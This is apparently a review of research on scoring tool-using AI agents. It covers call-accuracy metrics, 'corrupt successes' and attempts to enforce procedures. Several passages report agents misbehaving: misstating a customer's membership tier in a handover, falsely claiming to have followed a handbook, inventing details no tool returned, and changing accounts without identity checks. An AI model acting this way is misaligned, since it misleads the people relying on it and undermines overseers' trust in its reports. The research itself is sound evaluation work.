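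A numeric answer scores 1 if its error is within a set tolerance, and the score halves each time the error grows by another multiple of that tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, an answer that is 4 degrees off scores 0.5 and one that is 6 degrees off scores 0.25. This answer score had a correlation of 0.359 with tool accuracy, 0.357 with order and 0.193 with argument accuracy.

A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. At 0.36, a run whose tool accuracy is one standard deviation above average would, on average, have an answer score 0.36 standard deviations above average. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so tool accuracy accounts for about 13% of the variation in answer scores. It helps somewhat to predict the answer score, but runs with the same tool accuracy can still have very different answer scores.

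Nguyen and colleagues don't explicitly say whether they correlated individual runs (one model attempting one task) or model averages. The published averages for their 17 models give a correlation of about 0.86 between tool accuracy and answer score, so the 0.359 almost certainly comes from individual runs. Tool accuracy is therefore a good guide to which models will get better answers overall, but a poor guide to whether a particular run got its answer right.

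The relationship is similarly strong in TRAJECT-Bench, where the model averages for exact match and accuracy on hard queries have a correlation of about 0.85 across ten models.

The correlation for order is less informative than it looks because TerraBench's order score averages three parts, and only one of them, based on the longest common subsequence, depends on order. The other two measure which groups of tools the agent used and how often. If each refund tool were its own group, trace B would score 1 on both of these and 0.75 on the subsequence part, for an average of 0.92, even though the agent paid before checking eligibility. Most of the score measures coverage, which may be why its correlation is almost the same as that of tool accuracy.

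The low figure for arguments does not mean that arguments matter less, because argument accuracy covers only the calls that the evaluator could pair with a reference call. An agent that makes a few correct calls and then stops can therefore score well. GPT-5.4 had higher argument accuracy than GPT-5.5 (54.1% against 39.7%) but a lower answer score (12.3% against 26.5%). Wrong argument values were also among the most common faults, appearing in 69.5% to 96.8% of failed tasks, depending on the model.

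Nguyen and colleagues also combined the call scores to predict which runs would get every requested value right. Given one successful run and one unsuccessful run, the prediction ranks the successful one higher about 80% of the time. It may work partly by telling strong models from weak ones, since the strongest model got 22.9% of values within tolerance and the weakest only 0.9%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the analysis as a check on the scores, not a causal model.

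### Scores near the ceiling

A call score can't help predict success if every run gets the same score. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that investigates security alerts in cloud systems on 794 cases, made up of 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent used all the expected tools in every investigation, so its coverage was 100%. It recognised 97.1% of the attacks but dismissed only 73.4% of the false alarms.

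Experts also listed facts that a good investigator should discover beyond those in the alert. The agent reportedly found 41.9% of these in the attack cases, but the true figure may be lower. The results for the four attack types range from 18.0% to 41.9%, and their average weighted by the number of attacks is about 34%.

When coverage is always 100%, its correlation with any other score is undefined. Begimher and colleagues call this a ceiling effect and make tool coverage optional when testing the strongest models. They think it is more useful to ask what an agent learns from its tools.

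The ceiling exists partly because the measure is lenient. The expected tools include the cloud activity log, and an agent gets credit for using the log whether or not it searches for the right events. A stricter measure that checked the arguments might separate good investigations from poor ones, but some failures would remain. The agent found the fewest expected facts in cases where an attacker had run malicious files, because the activity log doesn't record what happens inside a machine.

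Liparulo and Pierri tested seven open models on the hardware-design benchmark, and the best one also came close to the maximum score. Gemma 4 31B made 99.0% of the expected calls correctly, and the server rejected 1.1% of its calls. Llama 3.1 8B made 55.4% of the expected calls, and the server rejected 35.3% of its calls. These results use the settings that gave each model its highest coverage, so the models could do much worse with other settings.

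The study reports no separate success score. Coverage is probably a better stand-in for success here than in the refund task, because most of the expected calls directly build the component the user requested. But average coverage doesn't show how many tasks the agent completed, and it leaves out requests the agent should refuse. GPT-OSS 20B had a coverage of 0.951, but on 20 requests where it should have made no call, it refrained only 25% of the time.

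A low failure rate can be even more misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B had to keep its full history across unrelated tasks, the share of rejected calls fell from 19.4% to 7.0%. Its coverage also fell, from 0.667 to 0.192, because the model had mostly stopped making calls rather than become more careful.

### Different routes to the same result

Successful runs can still differ widely in their calls. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 58 tasks that involved booking rides for simulated customers. Three LLM judges decided whether each run succeeded. People did the same tasks with the same tools, and their median number of calls was the reference.

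Han and colleagues then selected successful runs for people to compare. Of 496 such runs, only 28.8% had no more tool calls than the reference, and 10.3% had neither extra calls nor extra messages to the customer. So about 71% of them would lose marks under a score that penalised every call above the reference.

Some extra calls are wasteful. In one task, an agent made 25 calls where the reference was 7. It guessed a restaurant's location five times before using the address it had been given, and it also retried its bookings. But the reference is the median number of calls people made, so some of them probably exceeded it too. Extra calls can also be useful, for instance to check the travel time to several pick-up points.

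The people comparing the runs couldn't see the number of calls and judged only which run was more efficient. In 22 pairs that differed in extra calls but not in extra messages, they preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 pairs and the run with more calls in the other 11. Han and colleagues conclude that a count of calls can't show whether a particular call was wasteful. The number of extra messages predicted people's judgments better. When two runs differed by more than three extra messages, people always preferred the run with fewer.

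*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for invalid calls rather than extra ones. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments are valid, any earlier results it relies on are available, and the environment accepts it. One of the paper's scores is the share of runs in which every call was executable.

One study compared two GPT-5.4 agents on 200 BFCL tasks. The first wrote a plan and followed it without checking it, while the second had a language model check its plan against the tools' requirements before acting. Both agents succeeded on 94% of tasks, but every call was executable in only 47% of the first agent's runs, compared with 94% of the second's.

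The success rate combines clean runs with runs that recovered from an invalid call:

success rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the share of runs with no invalid calls, s is the success rate in those runs, and r is the success rate in the others. When Llama-4 Maverick followed unchecked plans, only 10 of its 200 runs had no invalid calls, and all 10 succeeded, so q was 0.05 and s was 1. Of the other 190 runs, 138 succeeded, so r was about 0.73. The overall success rate was therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.73 ≈ 0.74, and 138 of the 148 successful runs included at least one invalid call.

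Many invalid calls do little harm. In an example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number as the contact's identifier. The system rejects the call and changes nothing, so the agent looks up the right identifier and tries again. The failed attempt takes extra time, but the result is the same as in a run without the error. An invalid call would be more worrying in a system that charged for each attempt or carried out part of a request before failing.

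Checking the plan didn't always raise the success rate. On ToolSandbox tasks, the GPT-5.4 agent with a checked plan had more clean runs than the one with an unchecked plan (94% against 48%) but a slightly lower success rate (63% against 69%, with overlapping margins of error). On airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, three Llama-4 agents all had an 18% success rate, though their shares of clean runs ranged from 52% to 60%.

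This measure doesn't need a reference sequence, but it catches only mistakes that the software rejects, so it would miss the early refund in trace B and the $75 refund in trace D.

### Why these figures can't show cause

Better calls may well cause more tasks to succeed, but task difficulty could produce these results even if the calls made no difference.

Suppose a shop gives its refund agent 100 easy requests and 100 hard ones, and its final-state check covers only the refund. In this example, reading the policy has no effect on success. The agent reads it in 90 of the easy runs and 20 of the hard ones, because it is more likely to skip steps when requests are long and confusing. It is also more likely to refund the wrong item when requests are confusing.

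| Requests | Successes when the agent reads the policy | Successes when it skips the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 100 hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All 200 | 85 of 110 (77%) | 25 of 90 (28%) |

Across all 200 runs, the agent succeeds almost three times as often when it reads the policy, although reading it changes nothing. The correlation between reading the policy and succeeding is 0.49, higher than the 0.359 for tool accuracy in TerraBench.

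The difficulty of a request can strongly affect both scores. The simple and hard requests in TRAJECT-Bench share the same reference tools and differ only in their wording, yet the hard wording lowered Claude-4's exact match from 0.846 to 0.445 and its accuracy from 0.905 to 0.517. These averages can't show whether choosing the wrong tools caused the wrong answers. The model may also have misunderstood what the user wanted, which could lead to a wrong answer even with the right tools.

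Differences between models can create the same pattern. The table's totals would be identical if its rows were a strong model and a weak model instead of easy and hard requests. A strong model is likely to be better at choosing tools, filling in arguments, interpreting results and writing answers, so its high tool accuracy would go with good answers even if choosing the right tools contributed only a little. This is a particular concern for the correlation of 0.86 across the models in TerraBench, which range from small open models to some of the strongest commercial ones of the time.

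Some benchmarks also use one score to define the other. In the 2023 ToolTalk benchmark, a conversation counts as a success only if the assistant makes every expected call and takes no incorrect action. An assistant that met the user's request by another route would therefore fail. On 50 hard conversations, Farn and Shin reported a recall of 79.0% and a success rate of 50.0% for GPT-4, compared with 69.7% and 26.0% for GPT-3.5. Because success requires full recall, these results don't show that better coverage led to more success.

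Part of the gap between recall and success also comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If an agent has an independent 79% chance of making each of three calls, it has a 49% chance of making all three. The gap was much smaller in the easy conversations, which needed one call each. GPT-4 made the expected call in 27 of these 28 conversations. Of those 27, it succeeded in 26 and failed one because of an incorrect action.

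In RideWay, the overlap runs the other way. The efficiency score is 0 for a failed run, and for a successful run it is

efficiency = 0.88^(extra calls) × 0.78^(extra messages)

so a successful run with four extra calls and no extra messages scores about 0.61. Because failed runs always score 0, a model that fails often can't have a high average efficiency. On the 14 tasks that Han and colleagues set aside for testing, the correlation between models' efficiency and success rates was 0.959. Most of that relationship comes from the formula, so it isn't evidence that efficient agents are more likely to succeed.

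Comparing runs of the same model on the same task would remove the effects of model strength and task difficulty, but not the overlap between call scores and task success in a benchmark like ToolTalk. That would also require a separate check of success, such as whether the right email reached the right person.

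## Runs that reach the right result by the wrong procedure

The final-state check passes traces B and C, although the agent paid too early in one and never read the policy in the other. Several researchers have measured how often real agents succeed this way by comparing successful runs with the agents' written instructions. Their figures range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths of successful runs, and much of the difference comes from which rules they count.

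### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a program that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules and then look for violations in the agent's traces. The paper applies AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini).

In one run, an airline customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right two and received the full reward of 1, but AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100. Four times, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. It also broke a rule against subjective comments by saying that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and it didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That last requirement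 came from a plan that the language model had predicted for the task, so it may not match what the airline considers good practice.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the full reward in 58 of its 140 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of these (83%). Sharma and colleagues report the kinds of violation only for all 140 runs together, not for the 58 separately. Of the 723 violations in all runs, 449 were messages that combined text with a tool call. The agent skipped a required calculator call 11 times and a confirming look-up 30 times. In one of the calculator cases, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507 without calling the tool.

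The message-format rule may account for nearly all of the 83%. Sharma and colleagues appear to say that 128 of the 140 runs broke it. If so, only 12 runs didn't, and at least 46 of the 58 fully rewarded runs did. At most two of the 48 flagged runs could then have been flagged only for breaking other rules.

The number of violations is also a poor guide to how serious they are. o4-mini never broke the message-format rule, and it had the best score for following workflow rules (80.6, against 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude). But it was the only model that changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. Most businesses would probably consider those seven changes worse than the 449 badly formatted messages.

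Sharma and colleagues checked 13 reported violations by hand and found no false alarms, but all 13 concerned rules about the agent's replies in the telecom tasks. The language model is probably reliable on the message-format rule too, because violations are easy to see in the log. Its reports of skipped confirmations are more doubtful because they depend on the predicted plan.

### Corrupt success

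Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a *corrupt success* if it reaches the right final state but breaks a rule on the way. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then read the policy, the expected solution and the whole conversation, and answered these questions about each run:

- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
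- Did the agent describe the policy correctly?
- Did its claims about what it had done match its tool calls?
- Did it report the tools' results accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

Each answer counts as 1 or 0, and

gated success = success × the product of the six answers

so a single "no" turns a success into a failure. The last column of the table is the share of successful runs that failed in this way.

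| Model and tasks | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 has a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but a lower one when runs that break a rule count as failures. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without breaking a rule on only 24%.

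Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with GPT-5's verdict on 124 of them. They didn't do the same for runs that GPT-5 had passed, so the true rates could be higher if it missed violations. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have made its 27% rate too low.

Coverage and order scores would miss most of these violations. The 131 runs contained 178 errors. About 28% were actions the policy didn't allow or required checks the agent skipped, while 53% were false statements about the policy or the data. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed the customer as "regular", and then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary describing the customer as a Gold member. The colleague might well have paid compensation the customer wasn't due. The task required the look-up and an unchanged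 database, so the run had full coverage and counted as a success.

Some corrupt successes come from faults in the benchmark. In another run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, so the agent couldn't make the booking. The run passed only because the database hadn't changed, so it would have failed if the agent had made the booking the customer wanted.

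*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for a narrower fault that closely resembles traces B and C. In a *near miss*, the agent skips a check that the policy requires, but the outcome is right because the circumstances happen to be favourable. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies this idea to every database change in successful runs, testing whether the agent had first made the look-ups that the policy requires. A standard agent had missed at least one required look-up in 25.4% of changes on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. These are shares of calls, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of runs in the table, but they are the closest published estimate of how often a successful agent acts before it has checked.

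### Checks derived from manuals

Anand and colleagues give the most detailed account of which steps agents get wrong. Their system, MANTRA, turns a procedural manual into test tasks, and a program can check whether an agent follows their rules.

The system first divides the manual into sections, and a language model marks where one section refers to another. The system then picks a few sections, favouring those it has used least. The language model uses these to write a task with specific names and amounts, along with the checks that a compliant trace must pass. It separately writes a model of the procedure, which lists what must be true before each call and what the call changes.

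A *solver*, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, then compares the checks with the procedure model on traces of up to 16 calls. It first looks for missing checks, as in the earlier warehouse picker example. To find checks that are too strict, it then searches for a trace that the procedure model allows but that fails exactly one check.

The language model proposes a repair for each conflict, and the system repeats the process for up to five rounds. GPT-5.4 wrote both the checks and the procedure model, so the solver would not detect a misreading of the manual that appeared in both. Anand and colleagues inspected the surviving tasks and found no such misreading.

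Of 703 drafted tasks, 297 remained after the automatic process and 285 after the inspection. The final tasks cover six subjects, three of which come from τ²-bench. The others use an invented operations manual, an airline cabin-safety guide and a fan-written guide to playing a doctor in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*.

Six models, most of them small, each attempted every task five times, for a total of 8,550 runs. The models were Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.6 36B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 8B, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Together they failed 10,895 checks.

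| Reason for the failure | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A required call was missing | 6,349 | 58% |
| An ordering rule referred to a call that was missing | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The calls were in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent met none of the options in an either-or rule | 105 | 1% |

The first two rows account for the 76% of failures mentioned earlier. Missing required calls were the largest category for every model and every subject. Most of the missed calls were look-ups, such as an item's details (615 failures) or the office inventory (449).

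A required call counts as missing if the agent skipped it or made it with the wrong arguments. An agent that looks up order 4471 instead of 4417 would fail the same check as one that looks up nothing.

A run that skips a look-up may also go wrong for another reason. In one retail task, the customer wanted to swap an item in an order that was no longer open to changes. Qwen3.6 made six look-ups, found this out and changed nothing. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 looked up the order and immediately tried to change it. They failed the checks for the item look-ups they skipped, but the order record they had read probably showed the order's status.

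*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports the same pattern in longer office tasks, where agents sometimes ran a check and then ignored its result. In other failed runs, agents skipped a check and carried on as if it had passed. In nearly all the failed runs, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook.

MANTRA also doesn't score the result separately, so its figures don't show how many of the runs that broke a rule still ended well.

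### Why misordering looks rare

Ordering errors account for only 2% of MANTRA's failures, but this share can understate how often agents put calls in the wrong order, because an agent that skips a call can't misplace it. Suppose 80 of 100 refund agents never check eligibility, and 10 of the other 20 check it only after paying. Misordering then accounts for 10 of the 90 failures, or 11%, even though half of the agents that made both calls got the order wrong. Calculating MANTRA's error rate would require dividing its 250 ordering failures by the number of times an agent made both calls, but the published table gives only their share of all failures.

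The 2% also depends on how the rules are written. In one cabin-safety task, a passenger is shouting and refuses to stow a bag. The agent must classify the misconduct, tell the captain, try to calm the passenger and file a report. Two ordering rules require the agent to classify the misconduct and tell the captain before filing the report. If the agent never files the report, it fails three checks, all counted as missing calls. If it files the report first and does everything else afterwards, it fails two checks, both for order.

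Elkoussy and Perez used different rules and found the opposite pattern. They tested seven models on synthetic workflows of 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Every model did worst on order. Depending on the model, agents passed 86% to 98% of the checks on how often they called each tool, but only 11% to 69% of the checks on the full sequence.

Those sequence checks are much stricter than MANTRA's ordering rules, each of which concerns one pair of calls. An agent also fails the checks if it requests several calls at once when the reference makes them one by one. Many of the order errors evidently did not lead to wrong answers, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the sequence checks but gave the right answer 94% of the time.

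Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Machines*, study procedures in mobile phone networks, where they argue that exact order is essential. They score runs by exact match and sort the failures into five classes:

- *Wrong tool*: the agent calls a tool from outside the procedure, gets a tool's name wrong or passes it wrong arguments.
- *Duplicate*: it repeats a call unnecessarily.
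- *Premature stop*: it makes the first few calls correctly and then stops.
- *Wrong order*: it makes all the required calls in the wrong sequence.
- *No calls*: it doesn't use any tools.

In the main test, the agent had to authorise a device, find the internet address reserved for it and register that address. Four Qwen models each made 50 attempts in each of four set-ups, for 800 runs in total. In three set-ups the agent made the calls itself, while in the fourth a single tool ran the whole procedure. The three larger models were usually correct. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, often repeated calls, stopped early or called tools from outside the procedure. No run had a wrong-order error.

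This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the agents had the steps written out in order. A run also counts as wrong order only if it includes all the required calls. A run that skips authorisation but makes the other two calls doesn't clearly fit any of the five classes, although it may be the most worrying failure.

A second test used the three larger models and procedures of 5 to 50 calls, with 30 runs per model at each length. Qwen3-Coder-Next was almost always correct up to 30 calls but much less reliable at 50. The 9-billion and 35-billion-parameter models had already deteriorated sharply by 20 calls, and the larger one deteriorated faster. Most failures occurred because the agent stopped too early. An agent that stops after 30 of 50 calls has a coverage of 0.6 but a perfect order score on the calls it made.

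Each call in this test fetched a separate measurement for a region, such as average data speed, so the order of the calls made no practical difference. Leaving out 20 measurements would matter much more, because the agent has to flag any abnormal values.

### When a skipped step matters

Elkoussy and Perez argue that an agent advising on a patient's treatment is wrong if it skips a required check for dangerous side effects, even when its advice is right. The best argument for this view is that one right result is weak evidence that the agent will get the next case right. If 4% of refund requests are ineligible, an agent that approves every request without checking will still be right 96% of the time, and it will be right every time on a benchmark where all the requests are eligible.

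Elkoussy and Perez also have some evidence that such luck runs out. They asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects and gave them tools for reading the files. The two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but every correct answer contained a name, file path or number that no tool had returned. The models seemed to be relying on memory. Accuracy across the three models fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular, which the models had probably seen less often in training. (The projects also differed in size and complexity, so popularity may not explain the whole drop.)

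However, many listed steps are conventions, and skipping them harms nobody. Anand and colleagues removed several such requirements by hand. One check allowed a doctor to run a mineral test only once, although the manual set no such limit. Another required that a diabetic patient receive cookies, although the manual also listed yogurt, corn and cake. *AgentTrustCI* describes an agent that searches a catalogue before opening the right product page, although its instructions allow only opening the page. Whoever owns the workflow must decide whether the extra search is acceptable.

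A required step, such as a calculator call, can be only a convention for one agent but a safeguard for another. In the example that Sharma and colleagues give, Claude did the arithmetic correctly without a calculator. But Cao and colleagues found a run in which Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that the total was $282, when the tool results implied $542.

A useful test is whether any possible result of the step would have changed what the agent should do next. The eligibility check passes because a 40-day-old order should not be refunded. Verifying a customer's identity also passes, but looking up a profile that is already in the conversation usually doesn't. Some steps that fail the test are still required, such as one a bank must take so that an auditor can later see that it did.

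The strict view therefore fits tasks where the agent moves money, changes accounts, cancels bookings or gives medical advice, especially if the action is hard to reverse and the check sometimes fails. The lenient view fits research questions, data analysis and other tasks that mostly involve reading, if someone can check the answer directly. Many tasks, including the refund task, contain both kinds of step.

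A single violation rate does not separate serious violations from minor ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats all violations as equally serious and suggest weighting them by risk. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will ignore a tool's reports if it lists every small lapse alongside serious ones, and they want instructions to separate mandatory rules from advice. Software could then enforce the mandatory rules during the run, as *MENTOR* (2026) does.

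Benchmarks can also expose near misses without scoring the calls, by including cases in which the agent's eligibility check should fail. If half the orders in a refund benchmark were too old to refund, an agent that always paid before checking their age would issue refunds it shouldn't, and the final-state comparison would catch them.

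## Whether following the expected calls causes success

Strong models and easy tasks raise both call scores and success rates, so comparing different models or tasks can't show that better calls cause success. Lee avoids this problem by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. Other researchers change what the agent does by giving it a procedure one step at a time, blocking calls that come too early, or training a model to match reference calls. These interventions usually improve the calls, but their effect on success is much less consistent.

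### Same model, same task, different results

Lee analysed about 7,000 recorded runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in 32 applications such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Among the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, the model always failed in 65%, always succeeded in 12.5% and had mixed results in the other 515 (22.5%). The study compares successful and failed runs within each of these 515 pairs.

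The expected tools are again those that more than half of a task's successful runs used, but here Lee counted only runs by other model families. For example, Claude runs didn't count toward the set for a Claude model, so a family's usual tool choices couldn't inflate its own score. The method required at least three successes from other families, which left 488 pairs.

The score is the Jaccard similarity between the tools in a run and the tools in the set, so missing and extra tools both lower it. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.077. This gap is smaller than the 0.10 drop from leaving out one tool in a set of ten. In about 40% of the pairs, the successful runs were no closer to the set than the failed ones.

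Some of the gap comes from obvious choices, such as using Notion tools for a Notion task. When Lee left out tools named after the task's application, the gap fell to 0.036. Adjusting for run length made less difference, leaving a gap of 0.053.

Lee also tried measures that take order into account, such as edit distance. The results were in the same direction, but the statistical support was weaker. The study therefore provides stronger evidence about which tools an agent uses than about the order in which it uses them.

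### A gap that opens late

Lee argues that straying from the usual tools causes failure. Within a pair, the model and the task are the same, so only random variation in the model's output separates a success from a failure. But that variation also affects how the model reads a result, which arguments it fills in and whether it notices a mistake. A misread result could lead to both a wrong answer and unusual calls later on, even if those calls did no harm. Lee acknowledges that the study can't rule out a hidden cause of this kind.

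The timing of the gap raises another problem. Lee measured it at five points in the run, using 454 pairs:

| Share of the run completed | Gap between successful and failed runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

Only the last two figures differ from zero by more than chance would explain, and the 75% figure barely does. About 60% of the final gap appears in the last quarter of the run.

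Lee's explanation is gradual drift, in which each unusual call makes another more likely. After a call to a tool outside the set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. But an agent that is already failing would produce the same pattern. It might try one unfamiliar tool after another, or give up before it reaches the tools that finish the task.

In Lee's example of how this can happen, an agent running GLM-4.6 has to create a GitHub milestone from a data source. The expected set contains three tools, which fetch the data, write a file and declare the task done. The successful run takes six steps. In the failed run, the agent makes the same first five choices, then switches to a tool that fetches web pages, makes 32 more calls outside the set and ends without writing the file. The gap for this pair is 0.694, more than ten times the average.

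Two of the three expected tools are the ones an agent uses to finish this task, so the failed run scores low partly because it never finished. Similarly, a refund agent that never calls `issue_refund` would have lower coverage, but the missing call would be the failure itself rather than a cause of it.

### The estimated gain from restarting runs

Lee estimates that a monitor could raise the success rate of the runs it restarts from 44.9% to 53.7%. The monitor would check each run three-quarters of the way through and restart the lowest-scoring third of runs. Nobody has tested this by restarting runs. Lee derives the estimate from a statistical model and assumes that restarted runs would stay as close to the expected tools as successful runs do.

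That assumption seems generous, because a restarted run is another attempt by the same model. Lee's counts imply that attempts in the mixed pairs succeed about 49% of the time. If the flagged runs come from typical mixed pairs, a fresh attempt would produce about half of the predicted gain even if the choice of tools had no effect. A real monitor also couldn't identify the mixed pairs in advance. In most pairs the model failed all three times, and restarting those runs would probably waste money.

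Lee proposes an experiment that would give a better answer. Researchers would copy a run at the 75% point, let one copy continue unchanged, and steer the other towards the expected tools by either resetting it to a standard opening or adding a hint to the prompt. It would be worth adding a third copy that simply starts again, to show how much of any gain comes from having another try.

### One step at a time

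Schabert and Peters changed how agents worked by giving four models the same written business procedures in two ways. In one version, the system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released each new instruction only after the model reported that it had finished the previous one. Agents in this second version could not plan ahead or change the order of the steps.

The main results cover 12 business domains, with about 1,880 runs per model for each version. A run counted as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

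| Model | Runs that followed the procedure | Change in success rate | Change in rate of successes that followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | +2.3 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | −3.8 | −1.7 |

All four models followed the procedure more often, but the three larger ones succeeded less often. Ministral's success rate rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. Most of its 6.5-point gain in the last column came from replacing correct answers that skipped the procedure with correct answers that followed it.

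The improvement in coverage also depends on the lenient threshold. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the share of runs that followed the procedure fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

In one domain, where the agent has to verify businesses, success fell as coverage rose. With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek answered 73 of 90 cases correctly, but in 36 of those it had called fewer than half of the expected tools. With one instruction at a time, it answered only 35 correctly, all by following the procedure. Correct answers that followed the procedure only fell from 37 to 35, so nearly all of the drop came from losing the 36 that had skipped most of the expected calls. Whether the drop is a loss depends on whether the business using the agent wanted correct answers or completed checks.

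Following the procedure can cause a wrong answer if a tool is faulty. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse domain from the main results because its barcode tool disagreed with the benchmark's answers in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek was right in 45% of runs when it went step by step and used the tool. With the whole procedure, its accuracy rose to 57% because it skipped the tool and read the barcode status from the task's data.

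The effect also varied with the type of procedure. Averaged over the four models, the rate of successes that followed the procedure rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked traffic, where agents had often skipped steps. It fell by 21.6 points in video classification, where the procedure branches and an agent that sees only one step can't look ahead.

This experiment is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, because the models did the same tasks in both versions. But it tests the whole method of delivery, not coverage alone. The step-by-step version also gave the model shorter instructions and extra guidance, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. Schabert and Peters had debugged the procedures using traces from this version, which may have favoured it.

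### Blocking calls that break the rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested a more direct intervention on their synthetic arithmetic workflows. They ran seven models 360 times each in three settings. In the baseline, the agent could make any call. Under "block-and-warn", software blocked a call that broke a rule and sent the agent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it. Under "soft-block", the software blocked repeated calls too, and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

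The table compares the baseline with block-and-warn, and its last column gives accuracy under soft-block. Compliance is the weighted share of rules the agent followed.

| Model | Compliance | Correct answers | Correct answers, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% → 96.1% | 50.8% → 91.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% → 86.7% | 55.6% → 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% → 71.7% | 32.5% → 30.0% | 27.5% |
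| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% → 89.1% | 82.8% → 76.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% → 82.3% | 94.4% → 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% → 82.9% | 43.3% → 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% → 89.6% | 98.9% → 84.2% | 91.1% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five models but accuracy for only two. Elkoussy and Perez report an average accuracy gain of 1.9 percentage points, but this average combines two very large gains with five losses. They write that block-and-warn helps most models on both measures, but their accuracy figures don't support this.

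DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest case of better order without better answers. The share of full-sequence checks it passed rose from 15% to 66%, while its accuracy fell by 23 points. This doesn't show that correct order is harmful, because the blocked calls and warnings may have disrupted a model that was already getting the right answers without following the expected order.

The two large gains are also hard to interpret. Elkoussy and Perez found that warnings kept some agents working when they would otherwise have stopped, so some of the extra correct answers may have come from finishing the task rather than from better call order. Under soft-block, accuracy fell for all seven models, partly because an agent can't recover once the software has ended its run.

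### Training on the rules

Elkoussy and Perez also used their rules to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts each task several times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earned the highest rewards. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from closeness to the reference trace.

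After training on only 300 short examples, the model's compliance on the full benchmark rose from 56.2% to 77.5%, and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the gains did not come from making more calls. On workflow patterns that the model hadn't seen in training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%.

However, the reward directly credited correct answers, so better compliance may not explain the gain in accuracy. Testing this would require training the same model with a reward for correct answers alone. Compliance is also more likely to help on these tasks than on most, because the agent gets its answer by following the prescribed calculations. For one pattern of nested loops, both scores fell after training, and correct answers dropped from six out of seven to one.

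### Rewarding calls that match a reference

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, rewarded matching calls without checking the result of the task. They compare the model's calls with the reference calls and add three scores:

- the overlap between the two sets of tool names, from 0 to 1
- the overlap between the argument names, from 0 to 1 for each reference call
- one point for each argument value that matches exactly

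They then convert the total to a reward between −3 and 3:

reward = 6 × (match score / highest possible match score) − 3
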